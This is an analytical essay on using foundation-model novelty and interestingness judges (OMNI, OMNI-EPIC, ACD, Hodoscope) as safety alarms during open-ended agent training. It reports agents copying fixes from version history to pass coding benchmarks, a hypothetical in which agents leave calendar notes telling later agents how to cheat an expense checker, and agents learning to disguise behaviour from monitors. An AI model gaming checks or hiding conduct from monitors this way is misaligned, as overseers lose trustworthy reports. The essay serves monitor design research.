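
For Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, Zhang and colleagues used the Davinci version of GPT-3. In the prompt, they told it that a player wants to learn as many different skills as possible, listed the tasks the player does well, and asked for "True" or "False" on each remaining task. Three worked examples come first. In one, the player can collect wood, and the answers are "False" for collecting one, two or three pieces and "True" for everything else. The other two apply the same rule to making iron pickaxes and placing stone. These examples showed GPT-3 how to reject repeats, so it didn't need a deep sense of what people find boring to do so.

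The prompt for BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, works much the same way. GPT-4 is asked for tasks that are "novel, diverse and at least worth learning". In the prompt's examples, new combinations of known instructions count as boring, and a task with a new kind of action counts as interesting.

Zhang and colleagues stored the models' answers and reused them across runs, which greatly reduced the number of queries. Reuse would probably save fewer queries in a safety monitor, because each new behavior would require a new query.

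### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues chose 15 Crafter tasks as interesting, such as collecting coal or making a stone sword. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats of the 15, and 1,023 very hard tasks that they assumed the agent would always fail. They trained agents in three ways, with 10 random seeds for each and 100 million steps per run. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The figures are medians across runs.

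| Method | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 | 0.52 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 0.78 |

About 68 of the 82 tasks that OMNI's agents learned were repeats, while the agents that used learning progress alone learned about 46 repeats. OMNI's agents learned more repeats even though they hardly practiced them, presumably because an agent that can collect iron once can often do it again. This is good evidence that the tasks GPT-3 rejected added little to what the agents were already learning.

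OMNI also did best in BabyAI, but the gains were much smaller. BabyAI tasks chain up to five instructions, which gives 1,364 combinations, and most were too hard for the agents. Agents learned 8 tasks with OMNI, 4 with learning progress alone and 1 with uniform sampling. Average success across all tasks stayed below 1% for every method.

A third test used a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, where the number of possible tasks was unlimited. GPT-4 proposed new tasks without worked examples and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. OMNI's agents learned 13 tasks to a 60% success rate, compared with 2 for learning progress alone and 0 for uniform sampling. But those two methods drew tasks from randomly generated combinations of object states, and most of these tasks were too difficult. Much of OMNI's lead may have come from GPT-4 proposing tasks that were possible, whether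 or not they were interesting.

### How good were the verdicts?

To check the judge, Zhang and colleagues built an "oracle", a hand-written rule that gives interesting tasks a weight of 1 and all others 0.001. The interesting tasks are the 15 chosen tasks in Crafter and the tasks with a single instruction in BabyAI. They compared agents trained with the oracle to agents trained with the foundation model at four points in training. Only one of the differences was statistically significant.

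The comparison measures what the agents learned, so it gives only indirect evidence about the verdicts. A wrong verdict has little effect if the task already had a low weight or if the agent picks up the skill from a similar task. Ten runs per method could also miss a modest difference. The people who made up the boring tasks also wrote the rule, so the test is about filtering near-duplicates that were easy to define in advance, and it includes nothing like a behavior that surprised its designers.

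Zhang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of near-duplicate. They first added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", by pairing the 15 interesting tasks. The agent learned 96 tasks with OMNI, 101 with the oracle and 67 with learning progress alone. Some of the differences between OMNI and the oracle were significant this time, though still small.

Synonyms caused more trouble when Zhang and colleagues added tasks like "gather wood", which has the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 rejected all the synonyms as repeats, and OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 for learning progress alone, while the oracle learned 389. The synonyms were not repeats for the agents. Each agent received its task as an unordered set of words, with nothing to connect "gather" to "collect", so it had to learn "gather wood" from scratch. When Zhang and colleagues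 explained this in the prompt, GPT-3 accepted the synonyms, and the agents learned 393 tasks.

Even the experimenters labelled synonyms inconsistently. They introduce them as boring tasks, but the oracle counts synonyms of the 15 original tasks as interesting. Whether "gather wood" is new depends on what the agent knows, and the model can take that into account only if someone supplies the information. In early trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their judgments of synonyms when given success rates showing that the agent performed differently on them. Performance data could therefore supply some of the missing information, although this result was preliminary.

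### A judge against an embedding distance

In another *OMNI* experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the foundation model's judgments with a program that turns each task description into an embedding and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. Once one task in a cluster counts as interesting, the rest count as boring. The researchers compared the two versions by running both 10 times, for 30 million steps each.

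When all the boring tasks were repeats, the two versions performed about equally well. An embedding is enough to tell that "collect 4 wood" is close to "collect wood", and it takes far less compute than querying a large model. When the boring tasks also included compounds, the foundation model did significantly better at every point tested.

Zhang and colleagues use an example to explain how a foundation model's judgment differs from embedding distance. "Collect wood and stone" is longer than "collect wood" and has a different grammatical structure, so its embedding may be farther away. "Collect coal" changes only one noun, so its embedding may be closer. Yet an agent that can already collect wood and stone would learn more from collecting coal. The foundation model can infer this from the list of known skills, while the embedding mostly reflects the wording. The same reasoning could be a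 weakness in a safety monitor, because a dangerous skill may be a combination of harmless ones.

The experiment tested both tools only on short task names. The distance measure and the judge might each behave differently on recordings of what the agent did.

### OMNI-EPIC and the second verdict

In the first OMNI, people set the limits of the world in which tasks could occur. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let foundation models write the world as well as the tasks. Each task consists of a text description and a Python program that sets up a physics simulation, calculates rewards and determines when an episode ends. The main robot, a simulated R2D2, can move, turn and jump. Its tasks have included knocking down a tower of blocks and touching a button that lowers a drawbridge.

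The system keeps an archive of tasks that robots have learned or failed. To create a new task, it picks an archived one at random and retrieves similar ones, five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus reads these and proposes a next task, which should be interesting and not too hard. It then writes the program for that task, with up to five attempts to fix errors.

Before any training starts, OMNI-EPIC puts the new task through a second check. It embeds the task, finds the 10 archived tasks with the closest embeddings, and gives them to GPT-4o along with the new task. GPT-4o writes out its reasoning and ends with "Yes" or "No". If the answer is "No", the system discards the task. Faldor and colleagues added this step because the archive can outgrow what a model can read at once, so the proposing model may not have seen a close match. They also note that evaluating an idea is often easier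 for a model than coming up with a good one. They compare the step to a researcher searching the literature before publishing.

This method already combines a distance measure with a judge. The nearest-neighbor search selects the tasks for comparison, and GPT-4o judges whether the differences matter. Each judgment takes about the same amount of computation as the archive grows. But GPT-4o cannot correct a bad search. If the embedding places an equivalent task far away, perhaps because its code looks different, GPT-4o will not be shown that task and may accept a repeat as new.

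The wording of the prompt also limits what a "Yes" means. A task counts as interesting if any one of these is true:

- It is novel compared with the old tasks.
- It is creative or surprising.
- It is fun or engaging to watch.
- It is not too easy for the robot, given its current skills.
- It is useful according to humans.

A near copy of an old task could pass because it is fun to watch. That does little harm in a system designed to produce varied training material, but in a monitor that used this prompt, "Yes" wouldn't be a reliable sign of novelty, so the monitor would need a separate question about it. None of the five conditions concerns danger either. Faldor and colleagues put a line about avoiding harm to humans in the prompt for proposing tasks, but not in the judge's prompt.

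Rejections may be rare because a task can pass in so many ways. In the training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, GPT-4o rejected only 1 task, while the robots learned 16 and failed 6.

### What the OMNI-EPIC experiments measured

To test whether interestingness made a difference, Faldor and colleagues ran a version that removed the request for interesting tasks from the task-proposal prompt and skipped GPT-4o's check. They also ran a version without an archive. For these runs, they assumed that robots would succeed at every task, so they didn't have to train them. They then reduced the embeddings of all the tasks to two dimensions, laid a grid over them and counted the squares each version filled.

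The full system filled the most squares, so asking for interesting tasks does seem to produce more variety, but the evidence is thin. Faldor and colleagues ran each version three times and report a significant difference ($p < 0.05$). With so few runs, an exact two-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, at least if it compares one number per run. In shorter runs that did include training, the differences were not always significant. The experiment also removed the request and the check together, so we can't tell how much GPT-4o's verdict contributed.

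Faldor and colleagues then measured progress over time. An earlier measure, ANNECS, counts the tasks that a system creates and eventually solves, leaving out any that are too easy or too hard. Their measure, ANNECS-OMNI, also requires a foundation model to judge the task interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs of each version, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both reduced versions, and its score kept rising until the runs ended.

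ANNECS-OMNI is partly circular, because it uses a foundation model's verdict to grade a system that selects its tasks with a foundation model's verdict. OMNI-EPIC's scores on ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI were identical, so the foundation model judged every task the robots learned to be interesting. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that all the learned tasks were interesting, but a judge that approves almost every task could produce the same result. OMNI-EPIC also beat the other versions on plain ANNECS, so its lead doesn't depend on the circular part of the measure, although the claim that its tasks stayed interesting does.

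*OMNI-EPIC* compares only its success detector, which is code that a language model writes for each task, with human judgment. Fifty participants watched videos of robots and said whether each had completed its task. They agreed with the detector 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't measure whether people would have found the tasks interesting. It does suggest that a fair number of tasks in the archive are wrongly labeled as learned or failed, and the model that proposes new tasks relies on those labels.

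OMNI and OMNI-EPIC both used models from 2020 to 2024, which newer models have since surpassed. Their scores are now mostly of historical interest, and a developer would want new measurements of any judge in use today. The loop and the prompts are still more useful than the scores because neither depends on a particular model.

### Do people and models agree on what is interesting?

Two studies from 2025 asked people and models to rate the same things. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) used 1,000 photographs from Flickr. For each photograph, five online workers said whether it was interesting to them, and GPT-4o answered a similar question five times. The workers' majority answer matched GPT-4o's on 92.9% of the photographs.

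Nearly all the answers were "yes", which makes this result less impressive. On photographs where at least four of the five workers agreed, they said "yes" 99.9% of the time, and GPT-4o matched them on 93.6%. A program that always answered "yes" would have matched them more often. Both people and models seem to find something interesting when asked to look for it. OMNI-EPIC's check used the same kind of question and rejected only one of 23 tasks.

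Abdullahu and Grabner then showed GPT-4o 2,500 random pairs of photographs, each in both orders, and asked which photograph was more interesting. In 36% of pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever photograph came second, so they dropped those pairs. On the rest, it agreed with the majority of workers 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 73.8% on pairs where at least four workers agreed and fell to 56.5% where the workers split three to two. If the dropped pairs count as guesses, overall agreement is roughly 60%.

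GPT-4o was also more consistent than people. When asked the same question repeatedly, it gave the same answer at least four times out of five on 95.5% of the pairs, whereas workers reached that level of agreement on 56.3%. Repeating a question to one model is therefore a poor way to check whether its answer is right, and swapping the order of the items reveals more. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups, did not change its choices on the 116 pairs that passed the order check. Prompting a model to answer "as a security expert" may likewise not change its judgment, although this test covered only demographic roles and everyday photographs.

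Models' judgments came closer to people's in a study of mathematics problems. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants to rate problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and compared their average ratings with those of 12 language models. Depending on the model, its averages accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the human averages. When Mishra and colleagues split the participants in half, one half's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted a group's average ratings about as well as another group of people did.

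However, the set contained only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was included to catch careless participants. Nearly any rater would put it near the bottom, which probably makes agreement look better. The spread of the ratings also differed. Mishra and colleagues measured how far a model's ratings of a problem would have to shift, on average, to match the full range of human ratings. That distance was 12.4 points for Mistral 7B, a small model, and 21.2 for GPT-5, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the human group. Zhang and colleagues had expected OMNI to improve as foundation models did, but this evidence suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily closer to human taste.

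The models' ratings of interest also tended to track difficulty closely. Difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest in a typical participant's ratings, but 90% or more in the ratings of models trained to reason at length before answering. If this pattern carries over from mathematics to the behavior of agents, a judge might overlook something simple but strange, such as the ExploitGym message board, which took little technical skill to start.

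Neither of these studies gave its raters earlier items to compare against, so they measure interest more than novelty. Bhushan and colleagues' annotators did rate novelty, but the comparison described earlier was between their ratings and an embedding distance, with no foundation-model judge involved.

Mishra and colleagues got closer to the range of human opinion by pooling ratings from several models. The best pool contained three Mistral models and OpenAI's o3. When they chose pools on some problems and tested them on others, the distance from the human ratings fell to about 9.1 points, roughly the same as the distance between two groups of people. Adding more models tended to make the match worse, probably because models from the same family give similar answers.

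## How could a signal that selects training tasks become a safety alarm?

Using novelty scores and models of interestingness as a safety alarm is still only a proposal. Four searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no system that had run such an alarm during open-ended training. The searches didn't cover company websites or the news, so a laboratory may have built one without publishing it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracks whether unsafe behaviors emerge as agents explore and teach themselves over long periods, so a developer would also have trouble testing such an alarm.

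The closest existing tool, *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), works on recordings of finished runs. It summarizes each action in words, turns the summaries into embeddings, and highlights the kinds of action that one group of agents performs much more often than others. A person then reads a few examples. In a comparison of models on the coding benchmark Commit0, it highlighted agents that were copying answers from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed that history, the score of the worst-affected model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Nobody had set the tool to look for copying, so this kind of pipeline can find behavior that nobody listed in advance.

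*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to monitoring training by analyzing runs in which language-model agents learn by trial and error. The agents earned a small reward for each message they sent and learned to send duplicates. A researcher looking into this noticed that the agents had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned them nothing. The paper leaves monitoring live runs to future work.

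### What would have to change

OMNI-EPIC's judge reads a task's description and code before any robot has tried the task. These show what the task requires but not how an agent will do it. The description "Arrange a budget meeting" is the same whether the agent sends out invitations or searches everyone's private email for a free hour. An alarm therefore has to read a record of what the agent did. This record is much longer than a task description. It also exists only after the agent has acted, so the alarm can stop a dangerous behavior from spreading but can't prevent the first case.

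A curriculum also discards dull tasks, since practicing them is wasted effort. An alarm can't do the same, because dull behavior can be harmful, as when the OpenClaw agent deleted its user's email. A monitor that first filters out dull behavior will never check it for harm.

Mistakes are also more serious in a safety alarm. If OMNI-EPIC wrongly rejects a good task, it generates another, and if it accepts a dull one, it wastes some compute. If an alarm wrongly dismisses a behavior, a dangerous skill may go unnoticed. Suppose a miss is 10,000 times as bad as having to do a review. Then any behavior with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous is worth reviewing, even though nearly all of those reviews will find nothing.

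*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memories, tools and workflows, separates usefulness from safety in a similar way. In its model of such an agent, one score estimates how useful an update would be, but even a high-scoring update is allowed only if there is enough evidence that it is safe. A curriculum has only the usefulness score, so an alarm needs a safety condition built from scratch.

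### The shared calendar, step by step

Suppose a developer trains agents in simulated office software, using a program that keeps generating new tasks. The agents remember nothing from earlier episodes, but their shared calendar carries over. One agent books a meeting, then adds an event for the following Monday called "Room check", with the description: "Expense task: the checker only looks at the total. Skip the receipts." A later agent with the expense task follows the advice, earns full marks and leaves a note of its own. The developer's hazard list covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulating people and self-copying, but not agents leaving advice for later agents.

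The table follows the first note through a possible pipeline. The example and its numbers are invented.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the episode | The agent's actions, and the calendar before and after | A log of 41 actions, and one new event that outlasts the episode |
| 2. Describe it in words | The log | "Wrote task instructions in a calendar event, for a later agent to follow" |
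| 3. Embed the description | That sentence | A list of 3,072 numbers |
| 4. Compute the novelty score | The list of numbers, and the archive | Nearest neighbors at 0.41, 0.44 and 0.47; score 0.44, above the threshold of 0.35 |
| 5. Show the judge the nearest archived behaviors | The description, the event, and the neighbors: an agenda, a reminder to a manager, a comment for a colleague | "New. The earlier notes were for people, and this one is for another agent" |
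| 6. Compare with the hazard list | The description, the event and the list | No entry fits, so the behavior is unmatched |
| 7. Ask separately about harm | The description and the event, without the earlier verdicts | "Minor in one episode. If it spread, agents could share ways around the checks" |
| 8. Decide | All of the above | Review |

At the last step, the developer could log a behavior with no plausible harm and take no further action. If the harm would be minor, the system could watch for repeats. A person would review anything that could become serious. Training would pause if the behavior already affected real people or outside systems, or if it was spreading faster than people could review it.

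The log has to connect episodes because, read separately, one shows only a meeting being booked and the other only an expense report with missing receipts. Chen and colleagues argue that information that was harmless in one context can become unsafe when an agent stores it and reuses it elsewhere. They also distinguish permission to store information from the authority to influence later decisions. The office agents had permission to write calendar events, but nobody had decided that agents could take instructions from them.

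Hodoscope's summaries have two lines of about ten words each, one for what the agent did and one for why. They leave out file and project names so that similar actions end up close together when embedded. Embedding the summaries instead of the raw text helped a lot in one of three tests, where a reviewer using the tool's ranking reached the first confirmed case of cheating after 3 actions on average, rather than 31. The gain was small in the other two tests.

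But a summary can also omit the evidence. Hodoscope prompts the summarizing model not to repeat the content of successful output, such as lines of code or search results. Under that rule, the model might summarize the second office agent's discovery of the note as "Read a calendar event, for checking availability", which looks like ordinary office work. The summarizer would need an exception for text that gives an agent instructions, and the judge should receive the original event as well as the summary.

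**Scoring.** *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to set the threshold for an alarm. Its robot monitor, AESOP, embeds each observation and compares it with a stored set of normal ones. AESOP scores each normal observation against all the others and sets the threshold at the value that a chosen share of the scores do not exceed. If the share is 99%, about one normal observation in a hundred triggers the next stage. The embedding check detected anomalies better than asking GPT-4 to reason about each scene, and it was 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over a network. However, AESOP assumes a mature robot whose normal operation is well documented, and agents in open-ended training have no settled normal behavior to compare with.

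The novelty score may be the weakest part of the pipeline. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating, using different reading orders:

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the actions already read | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Poorest fit with other groups' behavior | 4 | 20 | 87 |
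| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Selecting actions by their distance from what the reviewer had already read worked no better than random selection, although the results varied widely between runs. The third method, which is closer to comparing a behavior with a fixed archive, did much worse than random on SWE-bench, even though Zhong and colleagues tuned it with the correct answers. Hodoscope did best because it looks for actions that are common in one group and rare in the others. It therefore ranks an isolated oddity below a strange action that many agents in the group repeat.

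This suggests that the alarm should count repeats as well as measure distance. In novelty search, a behavior's score falls as more agents do the same thing. For an alarm, repetition should often raise concern, since one strange calendar note may be an accident but thirty in a week look like a habit. To detect such increases, the developer could compare recent agents with copies saved earlier in training, much as Hodoscope compares groups. Distance is better suited to catching a behavior that occurs in only one or two runs, which may never form a visible cluster.

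**Judging.** A judge may not recognize a problem that nobody has described to it. On SWE-bench, some agents used the command "git log", which lists a project's past changes, to find and copy the correct fix. When Zhong and colleagues showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the action as non-suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It changed its assessment only after they gave it a report of the exploit. This is one example from one model, but a judge could similarly dismiss the calendar note as a reminder. Asking narrower questions, such as who is supposed to read the note and what instructions it contains, might work better than asking whether it looks suspicious.

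The judge could also suggest a name for an unmatched behavior. However, *LumiMAS* (2025) tested free-text labels for failures in multi-agent systems and found that similar cases sometimes received different names.

**Asking about harm.** AESOP already separates novelty from harm. When its first stage detects something unusual, a language model decides whether the robot can carry on or needs to switch to a recovery plan. For example, a drone that finds its landing pad covered in burning debris might land in a field instead. *Towards Generalizable Context-aware Anomaly Detection* (2025) follows a similar sequence for cloud servers, where an unusual reading triggers a slower analysis of the logs to rule out harmless fluctuations.

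Both systems check for harm only after they detect an anomaly, so they could miss a harmful action that looks ordinary. The office pipeline should therefore compare every behavior with the hazard list, whatever its novelty score, and apply the harm question to a random sample of low-scoring behaviors. The sample wouldn't catch every harmful behavior that looks ordinary, but one that recurs would have some chance of reaching a reviewer.

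**Pausing.** While AESOP's language model decides, the robot stays on a path from which it can still either continue or recover. A developer could similarly keep flagged episodes out of the next training update until a reviewer has read them. This matters because deleting the notes may not be enough once training has rewarded agents for following them. The agents may look for advice in a shared document instead. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path proves an attack, but a repair has to hold everywhere the stored influence could become active again. They found little evidence on whether repairs last once learning resumes.

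### Keeping exploration close to known behavior

Sheth and colleagues propose several safeguards that overlap with this pipeline, as directions for research rather than tested systems. One is layered oversight, in which a monitor that uses few resources checks everything the system produces and passes some of it to supervisors that use more. In the office example, the novelty score would be the first monitor, followed by the judge and then a human reviewer.

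They also suggest keeping exploration within a set distance of behaviors known to be safe, by penalizing anything farther away during training. A formula could measure the distance in simple environments, while language-model judges could estimate novelty and risk in more complex ones. A limit of 0.35 would have excluded the first calendar note, and a penalty might have stopped the habit from forming. But the limit could also exclude a harmless new way of laying out a spreadsheet and might miss a dangerous sequence of familiar actions.

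A third proposal is a budget that limits how much novel or complex behavior the system can produce. The developer would adjust it to what people can understand and evaluate. Sheth and colleagues also describe a second open-ended system that would search for harmful behaviors in advance. A monitor could then measure how close the main system comes to those behaviors, in addition to comparing it with ordinary behavior. The reference set of harmful behaviors would include only those the second system had found.

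Limits on exploration could prevent a dangerous behavior from happening even once, which an alarm can't do. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark for this, in which a search has to discover as many new robot controllers as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. But the benchmark specifies the danger beforehand, so a good score wouldn't show that a search can avoid dangers nobody has listed.

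Sheth and colleagues consider the objection that such safeguards would undermine creativity. Tight limits could remove valuable discoveries along with dangerous ones. People who think current systems are too weak to do much harm may conclude that the safeguards can wait. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between safety and discovery with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share, which probably prevents much of the progress.

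Sheth and colleagues reply that rules close off only some possibilities and leave the system free to explore the rest. They accept that putting safety first might slow progress, but think it is better to prevent harm than to respond to it afterwards. Their reply works well for a narrow rule, such as never sending email outside the simulation, but is less convincing for a distance limit, which rules out everything sufficiently unfamiliar. They define an open-ended system as one that never stops producing novelty, so the developer would have to keep extending the limit as people approved new behaviors. Many small extensions could eventually allow behavior far from anything originally known to be safe.

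An alarm that only flags behavior is less exposed to this objection, because it leaves the search alone until somebody acts on a flag.

### Why the exploration reward should not be the alarm

Using the same novelty score as both a training reward and an alarm is a problem because training selects agents that score high on it. A developer who already rewards agents for novelty might still reuse the score, since this requires no extra computation.

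Suppose that before training, 1% of harmless behaviors and 60% of dangerous unmatched ones exceed the threshold. A flag then multiplies the odds that a behavior is dangerous by 60. After the agents have learned to earn novelty rewards, perhaps 50% of harmless behaviors and 75% of dangerous ones exceed it, so a flag multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The office agents could earn high scores by filling the calendar with random words, and the note about receipts would then be one of thousands of events above the threshold. Raising the threshold would help only until the agents learned to exceed the new one.

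This problem is severe for novelty search and random network distillation, which reward agents directly for novelty. OMNI's model of interestingness should be a more reliable alarm, because agents earn no reward when it judges a task interesting.

Penalizing flagged behavior creates the opposite problem. If the office agents lose reward whenever the alarm flags a note, they may learn to disguise their notes as meeting agendas. Zhong and colleagues cite OpenAI research from 2025 in which penalizing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning may have hidden them instead of removing them. Sheth and colleagues' proposal to penalize excessive novelty carries the same risk if one score both sets the penalty and raises the alarm.

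One remedy is a separate judge whose verdicts never affect rewards or the choice of tasks. OMNI-EPIC already does part of this with its success detector. Faldor and colleagues note that agents are less likely to exploit the detector than the reward function, because the detector doesn't affect how they learn. But the same language model writes the code for both, so both could contain the same misunderstanding of the task. The separate judge should preferably use a different model with its own prompt.

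Even a separate judge can influence training through the developers. If they respond to each flag by reverting to an earlier version of the agent and retraining until the flags stop, they select for agents that don't trigger the judge, including any that have merely become harder to catch. They could occasionally check for this with a second detector that they don't use for day-to-day decisions.

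The other remedy is to freeze the reference archive, as AESOP does with its stored observations, so that it doesn't change as the agents produce new behavior. Suppose the office pipeline instead adds the first calendar note to its archive straight away. A second, nearly identical note then has neighbors at distances of 0.05, 0.41 and 0.44. Its score is 0.30, which is below the threshold, so the alarm would stop firing just as the habit began to spread. Against a frozen archive, the second note would still score about 0.44, and so would the thirtieth.

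In open-ended training, though, an archive that never changes will eventually make almost everything look new, including harmless skills that the agents have had for months. The developer could instead publish dated versions of the archive, adding only behaviors that a person has reviewed and found harmless. Keeping the old versions would show whether a behavior stopped being unusual because someone approved it or only because it became common. But to keep the archive current, people would have to review new behaviors about as fast as the agents developed them.

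## What have automated searches for unknown capabilities found?

Nobody seems to have published results from an alarm like the one for the office agents. However, researchers have combined a nearest-neighbor search with a foundation-model judge to look for abilities that finished models have but existing tests don't cover. The main example is ACD, presented in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025). In ACD, one foundation model, the "scientist", invents tests for another, the "subject", and the same model can play both roles.

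ACD gives a model unusual tasks, whereas an alarm goes off only when agents do something unusual on their own. ACD can therefore reveal a skill that the model has never shown, but only if the scientist model proposes a task that requires it.

### One round of the search

The scientist writes "task families". Each is a short Python program containing two similar tasks, instructions for the subject and a scoring function, along with a description of the ability it should measure. The archive starts with trivial families, such as one that asks the subject to repeat "Hello, world!" exactly. A round then has four steps:

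1. **Propose.** The scientist reads one earlier family in full and summaries of several others, then writes a new one. Its prompt asks for tasks that could reveal surprising capabilities or failures.
2. **Revise.** The subject tries the tasks and the scientist sees the result. It can revise the family up to five times to fix errors or change the difficulty.
3. **Filter.** An embedding search finds the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new one and decides whether it is "interestingly new", a test borrowed from OMNI. If the answer is "No", the program discards the family.
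4. **Test.** The subject attempts the tasks five times and needs a success rate of at least 60%. Code checks answers to tasks with a single correct solution, and a GPT-4o judge marks the rest.

The filter's prompt suggests that GPT-4o consider the task's topic, its difficulty, the ability it measures and whether the subject succeeded. Including the outcome brings the filter slightly closer to an alarm than OMNI-EPIC's check, which runs before any attempt. But GPT-4o is given only the outcome, not how the subject reached it, so the filter couldn't distinguish a subject that solved a task honestly from one that exploited a bug in the scoring function.

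### What 5,000 rounds produced

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and produced 1,330 accepted families. That is 9 cents per round, or 34 cents per accepted family. A clustering program sorted the families into 25 groups, and GPT-4o gave each group a label. These are some of them, with the labels shortened:

| Group | Families | Automatically scored success rate |
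|---|---|---|
| Creative generation, logic puzzles and computational reasoning | 185 | 89.7% |
| Solving and creating puzzles | 104 | 70.2% |
| Dialogue and social scenarios | 61 | 100% |
| Spatial manipulation and navigation | 51 | 74.5% |
| Legal interpretation and drafting | 41 | 100% |
| Advanced mathematical reasoning | 31 | 54.8% |

Across all 25 groups, the automatic scores put GPT-4o's success rate at about 89%.

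None of the 25 labels names a danger on OpenAI's lists, such as cyberattacks, weapons or undermining safeguards. The labels may hide individual tasks that involve these dangers, but there is little sign that the search rediscovered them. Finding known dangers would be a sensible minimum test for a method meant to find unknown ones. The lack of such findings is partly due to the design. The scientist is prompted to seek breadth and surprise, with no mention of harm, and every task is a single exchange of text, so the subject cannot, for example, leave notes for other agents.

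Lu and colleagues highlight some surprising failures. In one, GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. Current models would probably get this right, but it was a gap in a model that could write working code, and the search found it without instructions to look for it.

Another highlighted failure is less clear. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in its answer, which counted as a failure. But capitalizing each word had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a case-sensitive search for "dog" would find nothing to replace.

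In the most impressive success, Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved a new 17-clue variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbors. They searched for the variant online and didn't find it. However, the version they print has 15 clues and closely matches a puzzle that has circulated for decades, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.

Lu and colleagues had to choose these examples by hand. They first asked online workers which results were surprising, but the workers marked about 37% of the tasks, too many to serve as highlights. They then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it picked trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers considered notable. The search produced findings automatically, but people still had to identify the important ones, which is the step that matters most for safety monitoring.

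### What people checked

Online workers experienced with language models reviewed tasks from the run in which GPT-4o filled both roles. They saw each task's description, its instructions and GPT-4o's answer. They judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and suited to the ability being measured, which is good evidence that a model can write usable tests without much help. The survey cost $329, not much less than the search.

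The workers also said whether GPT-4o had succeeded, and the automatic scores matched their answers with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the scorer's "successes" that people agreed with, and recall $R$, the share of people's "successes" that the scorer also found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This number depends heavily on how common successes are. If people accepted 75% of the answers, for instance, a scorer that passed every answer would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.86. A high F1 therefore doesn't show by itself that the scorer detects failures well.

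The scorer passed answers that people rejected more often than it rejected answers that people passed. It agreed with people least on tasks they rated "very difficult". As tasks got harder, the success rate dropped steeply when people judged the answers but barely changed when the scorer did. Human error could explain some of this gap, since people had at most two minutes per task and may have misjudged specialized answers. But if the scorer's errors explain most of it, a search for dangerous skills using this scorer would overstate what a model can do on the hardest tasks, which would involve many of the most worrying skills.

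The scorer also marked some correct answers wrong. For example, it failed GPT-4o for correctly solving $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$, whose solutions are 1 and −2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that errors like this can come from the program that extracts the subject's answer. In a search for hazards, the same kind of error could make a dangerous skill look like a failed attempt.

### What nobody checked

Survey respondents judged whether tasks were clear, how difficult they were, whether GPT-4o succeeded and whether the result was surprising. They weren't asked to compare a family with its nearest neighbors, so the survey gives no evidence on how often GPT-4o's "interestingly new" verdicts were right. The survey also left out the families that the filter rejected, so it can't show whether any discoveries were wrongly discarded.

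This makes one of the main results hard to interpret. After 5,000 rounds, about 20% of new proposals still passed the filter. Lu and colleagues conclude that the search hadn't exhausted GPT-4o's abilities, which is plausible given how many things a language model can do. But a filter that accepts old abilities in new wording would give the same result. If each acceptance became a flag, the acceptance rate would also affect how much work reviewers had.

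Lu and colleagues do not claim that any finding was a new hazard, and they describe the safety benefits as possibilities. For instance, if the search revealed a new way around a model's safeguards, developers could fix the problem before release. Lu and colleagues recommend using ACD to supplement existing safety tests.

The researchers also ran three shorter searches of 500 rounds each, from different random seeds, and found roughly the same spread of tasks each time. They call this a stable "capability signature" for the model. The stability is useful for comparing models, but it also suggests that repeating the search would miss the same capabilities.

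### Changing the scientist

One way to reach those gaps is to use a different model as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, accepted families rose from 1,330 to 2,873 and groups from 25 to 46. The share of rounds that produced an accepted family rose from 27% to about 57%.

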